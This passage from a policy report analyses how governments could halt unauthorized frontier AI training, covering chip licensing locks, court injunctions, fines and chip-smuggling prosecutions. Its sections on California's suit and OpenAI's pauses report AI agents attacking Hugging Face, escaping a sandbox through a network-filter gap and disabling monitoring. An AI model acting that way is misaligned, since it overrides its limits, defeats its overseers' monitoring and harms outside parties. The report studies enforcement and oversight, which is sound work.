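Anyone with the regulator's secret key could issue unlimited licenses that the chips would accept as genuine. Stealing the manufacturer's firmware key would be just as serious, because the thief could install firmware that never checks for a license. Petrie recommends keeping keys in secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key compromises only some of the chips.

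The regulator could also divide signing power among several organizations. If any two of three could approve a license, a thief would need two keys to forge one, and no single organization could shut down the chips by refusing to sign. Requiring all three signatures would make forgery harder, but it would also let any one organization shut down the chips.

If the keys were lost, every chip would stop once its license expired, so Petrie wants encrypted backups kept in several places. He also suggests licenses that last days, so that owners have time to restore communication after a network failure. Longer licenses protect owners better from such failures, but they also give violators more time before their chips stop.

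Even without a theft, the government could misuse the system. It could refuse licenses to a political opponent's company, or to a foreign customer during a trade dispute. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that worldwide control of computing would have significant potential for abuse. They suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule, or using flexHEG only to verify claims, with no power to stop a chip. Joint approval suits a treaty between rivals, but it offers less protection if the approving states agree to exclude someone else.

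### Nvidia's "no kill switches" position

The dispute over back doors became public in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The agency cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in advanced chips, and asked Nvidia to explain the risks and provide documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a broader statement against building back doors into chips.

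In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. His main precedent is the Clipper Chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also notes that Nvidia's products run medical scanners and air-traffic systems. He accepts diagnostic software that customers know about and agree to.

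The single-point objection is strong against one remote command or signing key that works on every chip, but weaker against designs that divide signing power and use separate keys for each batch. Reber's objection to secrecy doesn't apply to flexHEG, whose designers want outsiders to be able to audit all of it. But publishing a design doesn't make it secure, and a Chinese customer who fully understood the mechanism could still refuse to depend on a license from the US government.

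Supporters of locks don't claim they would be perfectly secure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that need regular signatures and disable themselves if someone moves or tampers with them. Alongside export controls, these chips are meant to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work. An imperfect lock could do that, but owners would still bear the risk of the lock failing.

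The Chip Security Act, which mainly concerns checking chips' locations, has moved away from kill switches. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Senate bill ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which the center considered effectively a kill switch. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a House version from June 2026, states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

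This clause limits how officials can read the act, but it doesn't prohibit a manufacturer from installing a lock, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. It is therefore narrower than the explicit ban that the lobbying group CAIS Action Fund describes in *The Chip Security Act*. The group's technical reply to Nvidia is more convincing. Location software that answers pings can't slow or stop a chip, so Reber's argument against kill switches doesn't apply to it.

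### How much does a lock add to a power switch?

A lock on the chips adds little when the authority already controls the building, because officials can cut the power there. Koopmanschap and Barten expect licensing mainly to reduce the work of inspectors. Cutting the power is also faster than refusing to renew a license. If a 6.8-day license had just begun, the lab's 100,000 H100s could perform another 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it expired, more than twice the upper EU threshold.

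A chip lock is more useful in a building with many tenants, where cutting the power would also stop lawful work. Officials could withhold licenses for just the 20,000 chips that one affiliate uses in the split rental. But the cloud provider can usually end that affiliate's access faster.

Locks are most useful when officials can't find or enter the building where the chips are running. If the chips had working locks, they would stop within a week of the regulator refusing to renew their licenses. But the regulator must first learn which chips to refuse. The company that bought them could keep requesting licenses and pass them on to the hidden facility, and offline licensing makes this easy because the requests can be sent by email. If an inspector finds an empty rack at the buyer's address, however, the regulator can stop renewing the missing chips' licenses without knowing where the chips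 went.

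## Court injunctions and regulators' orders to stop

Today's chips would keep running even if a regulator withheld a license, so a government that wants to end a training run has to order someone to stop it. Courts can do this through injunctions, which are orders to do something or stop doing it. Agencies can issue their own orders if a statute lets them.

| Order | Who issues it | How long it lasts |
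|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | A judge, sometimes without hearing the defendant | In US federal courts, 14 days if the defendant had no notice, with one extension |
| Preliminary injunction | A judge, after hearing both sides | Usually until the case ends |
| Permanent injunction | A judge, after the plaintiff wins | Until a court changes or lifts it |
| Administrative order | An agency | Depends on the statute |
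| Export denial order | BIS | Up to 180 days for a temporary order, which BIS can renew; often years as a penalty |

### When can a judge stop a run that has hurt nobody?

The US Supreme Court set out the federal test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order serves the public interest. Environmental groups had asked for limits on Navy sonar during exercises because the noise might injure whales. The Court ruled that a possibility of harm was not enough and lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged.

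Suppose officials discover the undeclared job in the first test case after ten days. If the law required a permit, they could easily show they would probably win in court, because the lab has none. Without such a law, they would have to find another violation.

Irreparable harm would be the hardest thing to prove. Officials would argue that nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, but that shows only that a finished run is hard to undo, not that it will hurt anyone. Suppose experts testify that the model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, while keeping 100,000 chips idle for two weeks costs about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cost-benefit analysis strongly favors stopping the run, but a judge who applied *Winter* literally might refuse, because *Winter* requires harm to be likely and a 1 percent risk is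 not.

The government can more easily show that the balance of hardships favors an injunction. A developer can save the weights, wait two weeks and continue from the same point, so it would lose time and money in a short pause but keep the model. The developer could reply that its competitors will gain ground during those two weeks. If it is training the model for the military, it could also argue that the public interest weighs against an injunction, as the Navy successfully did in *Winter*.

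Judges have sometimes acted on a small chance of catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, reasoning that mistakenly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The order also rested on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically allowed injunctions. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

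Congress could make injunctions against training easier to get by writing a lower standard into the law. It would have to be explicit, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a labor case against Starbucks, that judges should apply the traditional test unless Congress clearly sets a different one. California's courts already make injunctions easier for public authorities to get. If a law provides for injunctions and the government will probably prove a violation, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

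### Who can order a halt in Europe?

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which its AI Office exercises, took effect on August 2, 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and then require the provider to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

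These powers may not cover a model that is still in training. The powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model are written for models already on the market, and the act exempts research and development before that point. The power to require risk reduction is more likely to apply. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. The AI Office could therefore argue that a company preparing a model for the EU market must reduce serious risks during training, by pausing if necessary. That argument would not work against a company that trains a model only for its own use. The Commission does not appear to have published an order restricting any model.

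Privacy regulators have used orders and court action to stop AI companies from using personal data. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. In July 2024 Brazil's authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, and lifted the order in August after Meta agreed to changes. Also in August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court to stop X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice.

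These cases show that a regulator can act against training before a model is released and get quick results from a company that wants to stay in the market. But the orders covered only personal data, so the companies could continue training on other material. A developer that used only licensed or synthetic data would give a privacy regulator little reason to intervene.

### American powers to stop a developer

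California's SB 53 lets the attorney general sue for penalties but does not expressly provide for an order to stop training. The attorney general can probably get one through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions against business practices that violate other laws. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to pause training when a model reached a certain capability, the attorney general could ask a judge to enforce the promise. A company can avoid this by promising less, since SB 53 lets it change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

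From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will provide a clearer basis for an order, because it will bar large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. New York's attorney general can already seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly or persistently break the law. A judge might therefore order a company to stop training until it files the statement, but the company could comply within a day by submitting its name, addresses and owners.

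The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It can ask a federal court for an emergency order if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking that ban or is about to. If it gets the order before starting its own administrative case, it has to start one within 20 days. In settlements with the FTC, the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed in 2021 to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos, and the weight-loss company WW agreed in 2022 to delete algorithms it had derived from children's data. Neither was a frontier developer, and the FTC might have no case against a secret training run that deceives no customers.

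The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster than a court because it can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing the company. The order bars a company from taking part in transactions involving goods subject to US export controls. In April 2018 BIS imposed a seven-year denial order on the Chinese telecom company ZTE, which announced within a month that it had stopped its main operations. ZTE needed a constant supply of American parts, but an AI developer with a working cluster in Texas could finish its training run without exporting or importing anything.

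BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for particular exports without a public rulemaking. In April 2025 the government used such a letter to require a license for Nvidia's H20 sales to China. The export-control order closest to a stop order on an AI developer is the government's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which limited who could use the models but did not stop any training.

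The president's emergency powers are less suited to stopping a training run. The Defense Production Act lets the president give defense orders priority and allocate materials and facilities for national defense. A president could try to reassign a cluster to defense work, which would interrupt the developer's own run, but the company would probably sue, arguing that Congress wrote the law to increase production. Once the president declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It might apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, but probably not to an American lab using its own chips. No president appears to have used either law to stop a training run.

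Several politicians want more direct powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave the shutdown decision to companies. Also in September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

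### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing how far its existing law applies to AI development. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part, and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

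California Attorney General Bonta makes two main claims against OpenAI in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight that it did not provide. The second is that the company's experiments are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares. He argues that anyone with an internet-connected computer has to bear the risk and cost of OpenAI's tests.

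The case is unusual because it concerns how a company develops models as well as what it sells. Bonta alleges that when OpenAI trains and experiments with new models, it deliberately omits or removes the protections its public models have. He also alleges that the company admitted to investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

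Neither claim depends on a permit or a compute threshold. Public nuisance law can restrict conduct that is otherwise legal. In 1997 the California Supreme Court upheld a preliminary injunction that barred alleged gang members from appearing together in public in a four-block area of San Jose. A judge could therefore limit dangerous training that no AI statute forbids, but the state would have to prove the danger. A secret run on a well-isolated cluster would give the state much less evidence than the attack on Hugging Face does.

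Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return improperly obtained money, give up related profits and pay civil penalties. If he wins, the judge could require better isolation and monitoring, or forbid certain experiments until OpenAI has put them in place. A complete ban on training would be much harder to justify, because an injunction should go no further than the harm requires.

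OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to stronger safeguards and published reports since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the safeguards work, they weaken the case for an urgent order. However, another agent reached the internet in September, after OpenAI had improved its security, and in October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Those incidents help Bonta argue that the danger continues.

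The case was still at its earliest stage in early December. The complaint's request for an injunction doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from training. To get an order before trial, the state has to file a separate motion, and no such motion or ruling appears to be public.

Four nonprofit groups have brought a broader suit under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, and to get a preliminary injunction they must normally post a bond to cover the defendants' losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If the order left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, the bond could be $67 million.

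Other states' suits against OpenAI mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida's attorney general also made a public nuisance claim in June 2026. But the court order Florida wants would stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

### Can an order arrive in time?

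The lab in the first test case needs about 29 days for its run. The table compares that with the time various steps take.

| Step | Time | Share of the 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt system, after a decision to stop | 35 seconds | About 0.001% |
| OpenAI's manual stop on September 20, after the alert | 2.5 hours | 0.4% |
| Restraining order, if the evidence is ready | Perhaps 1 to 3 days | 3 to 10% |
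| Usual minimum for an AI provider to respond before an EU measure | 10 working days | Nearly half |
| Usual minimum notice for an injunction motion in California | 16 court days, or at least 22 calendar days | About 75% |
| From Bonta's subpoena to his suit | 47 days | The whole run and more |
| From California's suit against Uber and Lyft to a preliminary injunction | 97 days | More than three runs |

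The Uber and Lyft case is a useful comparison because the state used the same competition law in the same court. The state sued in May 2020 over the companies' treatment of drivers as contractors and won a preliminary injunction in August. An appeals court put the order on hold, then upheld it in October. Voters changed the law in the companies' favor in November, and the order never took effect.

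Only a restraining order is fast enough to interrupt a month-long training run, and officials need evidence before they can request one. Gathering that evidence may take longer than getting a ruling. OpenAI answered California Attorney General Rob Bonta's September subpoena mostly with public information and redacted messages, according to his complaint. A regulator that already receives chip counts and training plans could present its evidence to a judge much sooner.

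Developers can also seek injunctions against the government. xAI asked a federal court to stop California's attorney general from enforcing AB 2013, a state law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. A lab that received an administrative order to stop training could ask a judge to suspend the order, and might keep training while the judge decided unless the law made the order effective immediately.

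Court delays matter less for slower training runs. The hidden facility needs 293 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so even after a 97-day wait, two-thirds of the run would remain.

### What happens when the operator obeys

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how quickly a willing company can stop. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company announced the first pause on August 18, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped only some of its work, while Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause.

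The next incident showed that an automatic stop can fail. On September 20 an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would do another 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP of training, well under 1 percent of a 10^26 run.

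OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The second pause lasted until October 1.

In November OpenAI described a central system that can stop model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it covers every research job in which a model generates output, including the attempts models make during reinforcement learning. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop model output if it fails too.

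Stopping the model's attempts at tasks would soon halt reinforcement learning, because the developer would have nothing new to score. OpenAI doesn't mention pretraining in its description. In that earlier stage, a model learns from existing text, and the chips produce weight updates instead of answers. An operator can stop pretraining by canceling the job in the cluster's scheduling software. Large clusters recover from several hardware failures a day by restarting from saved weights, so stopping a job does little damage, but the operator could also easily restart it. A judge would therefore want continuing proof that the cluster was idle, such as power readings and job logs.

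A company has no good technical excuse for missing a one-hour deadline to stop, but it is harder to prove that the company has stopped every copy of the job. According to Stan, experts quoted by Bloomberg point out that large models run across many data centers, not all of which the developer may control.

### When the operator refuses

A defendant that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. The judge can impose fines that grow every day, or jail the people responsible until they comply. These penalties work on a known lab with offices, bank accounts and executives within the court's reach, but work badly against a hidden facility until investigators know who owns it.

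Court orders can also reach the companies that supply the operator. A federal injunction binds anyone who knowingly helps the defendant violate it, so a cloud provider that learns of the order can't legally keep running the job. In some cases, federal judges can also order companies that did nothing wrong to help carry out a court order. In 1977, the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. A judge might similarly order a utility to disconnect the building where the training is running.

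Such orders can work even when nobody knows the defendant's name. In 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. A federal judge granted a restraining order without notifying them first, and the company that ran the .com registry cut off 277 internet addresses they were using. The same approach suits the split rental, because one order can cover all five cloud accounts and the providers can close them within minutes. It would be slower against the scattered run, since officials would have to find 100 sites and deal with many utilities and landlords.

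Cutting the power erases whatever is in the chips' memory, so investigators who need proof of what was running should copy the logs and weights first. Backup generators could also keep a data center running for a day or more, so officials may have to enter the building anyway.

With a criminal warrant, agents can seize evidence and equipment. Removing 12,500 servers would take a long time, but they can disable a cluster much faster by disconnecting the switches that link its servers. To keep the hardware permanently, the government would need a law that allows forfeiture for unauthorized training.

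An operator abroad can ignore an American judge if it has no property or staff in the United States. The judge can still bind American cloud companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can cut off the supply of chips, but stopping the machines requires help from the country where they are.

Copied weights are the hardest problem. A judge can order a company to hand over or delete every copy and to list everyone who received one. Immediate deletion would destroy evidence, so it would be better for a neutral custodian to hold the copies until the case ends. But no inspection can prove that an employee hasn't kept another copy on a few drives. The court can make it a crime to use or share such a copy against its order. The threat of prosecution would deter a company that wants to sell the model openly, but it would have little effect on someone who has already sent the weights overseas.

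## Fines and criminal penalties

When a court order comes too late, the government can still punish the developer, mainly to discourage the next one. The economist Gary Becker described the basic calculation in 1968. A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance that officials catch it × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose an unauthorized run is worth $100 million to its developer, and officials have a 20 percent chance of catching it. To deter the developer, the penalty must exceed $100 million ÷ 0.20, or $500 million. If the chance were 50 percent, the penalty would have to exceed only $200 million.

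This assumes that the developer keeps the model even if caught. If detection stopped the run, as in the earlier example of monitoring by cloud providers, a penalty above $400 million would be enough. A smaller penalty might deter a cautious company. But deterring a company that expected to gain $10 billion would require a penalty of $50 billion, more than almost any company could pay.

### How far existing fines fall short

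SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so California's attorney general would have to prove 500 separate violations to reach $500 million. New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had limits ten times as high.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company would need a turnover of about $17 billion to face a $500 million fine.

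| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance of detection needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Even 100% is too low |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | Even 100% is too low |
| EU, company with little revenue | €15 million | Even 100% is too low |
| EU, company with $10 billion turnover | $300 million | 33% |
| EU, company with $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | 7% |

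Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so actual fines deter less than the maximums in the table would. The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider under Article 101 yet. An investor-funded startup could also spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run while having almost no turnover.

Lawmakers could instead base the fine on the cost of the run, which investigators can work out from invoices. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped some fines at 10 percent of the computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the split rental, which costs $140 million, those caps would be $14 million and $42 million. A $500 million fine would be about 3.6 times the rental cost.

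### Is unauthorized training a crime anywhere?

No jurisdiction appears to make it a crime to train a model without permission. Most criminal laws about AI punish what people do with it, such as making sexual deepfakes. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, comes closer by criminalizing the making of image generators designed to produce child sexual abuse material. But that offense depends on the model's purpose, not on its size or whether its developer had a permit.

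A prosecutor in the United States would have to use more general crimes.

| Federal crime | Maximum prison term | What prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the Export Control Reform Act | 20 years | A willful export or transfer without a required license |
| Smuggling goods out of the country | 10 years | Knowingly or fraudulently exporting goods illegally |
| False statement to a federal agency | 5 years | A deliberate lie about something that matters to the agency |
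| Wire fraud | 20 years | A scheme to get money or property through significant lies |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | 5 years | An agreement to obstruct the government's work by deception |

The lab running the undeclared job might face a false-statement charge, but only if it had to report its runs to a federal agency. In the split rental, lying to cloud providers about who was behind the affiliates might be wire fraud, even though the providers would have been paid in full. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a defendant can commit fraud without intending to cause a financial loss. In February 2025, Singapore similarly charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

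Export charges could apply to the hidden facility only if its chips had crossed a border illegally.

### What did the defendant know?

The defendant's state of mind is often the hardest thing to prove. For a willful violation, prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, but not that the defendant knew which rule it broke. The Supreme Court explained this standard in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a license. An honest misreading of export rules should therefore not lead to prison. However, BIS can impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction without proving that the company knew it was breaking the law.

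A law against training without a permit would raise the same problem. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), which concerned doctors who prescribed opioids, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the doctors knew their prescriptions were unauthorized. Under a similarly worded training law, prosecutors would have to prove that an engineer knew the run lacked a permit, and perhaps also that it would cross the compute threshold.

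Messages and signed forms are the usual evidence. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* describes a failed attempt to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023. Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered them for a company in Thailand and signed a certificate stating that they were not going to China. When Matthew Kelly, another defendant, later drafted a message to potential partners, Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly told him, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Prosecutors included the conversation in their announcement of the charges, along with Zheng's alleged remark that nobody could use it as evidence.

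An unauthorized training run could produce similar evidence, since its operators have to discuss schedules, failures and what to leave out of reports.

### The chip-smuggling cases

Chip smuggling is the only AI hardware offense with a substantial record of criminal enforcement. US prosecutors announced six main cases against 16 people between August 2025 and October 2026.

| Case | Announced | Amount | Signs of diversion |
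|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles area | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips | Shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments | A real estate company exporting AI chips |
| Hao Global, Houston area | December 2025 | At least $160 million in actual and attempted exports | False labels and shipping papers |
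| Super Micro associates, New York | March 2026 | $2.5 billion in sales, at least $510 million of it diverted | Rapidly growing orders from one buyer |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Atlanta | March 2026 | $170 million order, never completed | A Thai buyer that nobody could verify |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles area | October 2026 | More than $300 million | False paperwork and shipments through third countries |

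The largest case concerns servers made by the California company Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company; Steven Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the final user. The department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

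Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. They held up shipments and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space. In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's warehouse, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). But prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working replicas.

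The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). One of his four counts was conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that he must give prosecutors information and testimony on request, and that he is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and its chief executive says the three men deceived the company. Its share price still plunged after the men were charged (Bloomberg Government, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With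 Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026).

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had received more than $50 million from China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Officials seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Workers for another defendant, Fanyue Gong, allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, SANDKYAN. After officials detained some of the equipment, a third defendant, Benlin Yuan, allegedly discussed a cover story for getting it back.

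Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes Hsu's conviction as the first of its kind. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. It also reports that the government announced the case on the day it decided to allow sales to China of a chip that made up much of the smuggled stock. That decision doesn't excuse earlier unlicensed exports, but it makes it harder to argue for a long sentence on national security grounds.

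Prosecutors charged four people in the Tampa case, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Dennis (2026) reports in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that Janford Realtor's owners exported 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. The company's name was a clue, and the US attorney asked why a realty company was sending such chips to Asia, according to Fox 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

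ALX Solutions opened soon after the United States restricted advanced chips in 2022. The Washington Times (2025) reports that investigators tracked its shipments to companies in Singapore and Malaysia that smugglers commonly use to hide deliveries to China. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* lists a maximum sentence of 20 years for the two defendants.

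Actual sentences may be much shorter. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the five prosecutions since November 2025 have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence.

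Other governments have started to bring cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

### How many smugglers get caught?

The three largest cases involve exports and attempted exports worth $510 million, $300 million and $160 million, or about $970 million in total. At roughly $50,000 per installed chip, that is about 19,000 chips, or 4 percent of the 450,000 that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 and 2025. If all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China, the share rises to about 13 percent.

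These percentages are very rough. The dates don't match exactly, the real price per chip varied, and researchers estimated the total partly from known cases. Investigators may also be working on cases they haven't announced. But if the chance of getting caught is between 4 and 13 percent, a fine would have to be about 8 to 25 times a smuggler's profit to make smuggling unprofitable.

Frontier training should be easier to police than server resale in that officials would have a much shorter list of suspects. Thousands of small companies could resell a few servers, but far fewer can assemble 100,000 chips. This advantage shrinks as the threshold for frontier training falls.

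The cases also took a long time. Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, allegedly exported servers in 2023 and 2024 (CNA, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer*, 2026), but agents did not arrest him until October 2026 (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). In the Atlanta case, almost two and a half years passed between the order for 750 servers and the arrests. Even the Super Micro indictment came ten months after the shipments of spring 2025, enough time for a lab to finish ten 29-day runs.

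Each case also needs many investigators and lawyers. Five prosecutors are handling the Super Micro case after an investigation by the FBI, BIS and the Justice Department's National Security Division. With so few officers abroad, BIS depends heavily on companies to notice suspicious orders. This worked well in the Atlanta case, where the server seller found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied on an email about the order. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the buyer, and the servers never shipped.

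### Bills with tougher penalties

The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to making unauthorized training a federal crime. Its maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as for a willful export violation. Senator Hawley also proposed criminal penalties in January 2025, in a bill that would ban trade in AI technology and joint research between the United States and China. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027.

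The bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would impose fines of at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a 29-day violation would cost $29 million. If the chance of detection were 20 percent, deterring a developer from a 29-day run worth $100 million would take a fine of about $17 million a day. The minimum would work better against a hidden facility that violated the law for 293 days, since it would owe $293 million. Because the total grows each day, daily fines also give a developer more reason to stop early than a single fixed fine does.

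State lawmakers have also proposed criminal penalties. A Tennessee bill filed in December 2025 would have made it a class A felony to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support. It does not appear to have become law in that form. Because the offense depended on the model's purpose, the bill would have covered a small chatbot trained for emotional support but not a frontier model built to write software.

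### Should unauthorized training be a crime?

Supporters of criminal penalties argue that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling to the Chinese company Huawei without licenses, then the largest penalty BIS had imposed on its own. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. But a fine of twice the profit makes violations unprofitable only if officials catch more than half of all violators.

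Criminal fines have a similar weakness. Hao Global's maximum fine is twice its gross gain from the smuggling. A similar limit would cap the fine for the $100 million training run at $200 million, far below the $500 million needed. A prison sentence can also deter founders whose company has too little money to pay a large fine.

Super Micro's history somewhat supports this argument. Gerut (2026) reports that in 2006, long before the current case, the company pleaded guilty to sending computer parts to Iran without a license and paid a $150,000 criminal fine. That fine is tiny compared with $2.5 billion in sales. But the two cases are almost 20 years apart, and prosecutors blame individuals for the second, so the second case doesn't prove that the fine failed.

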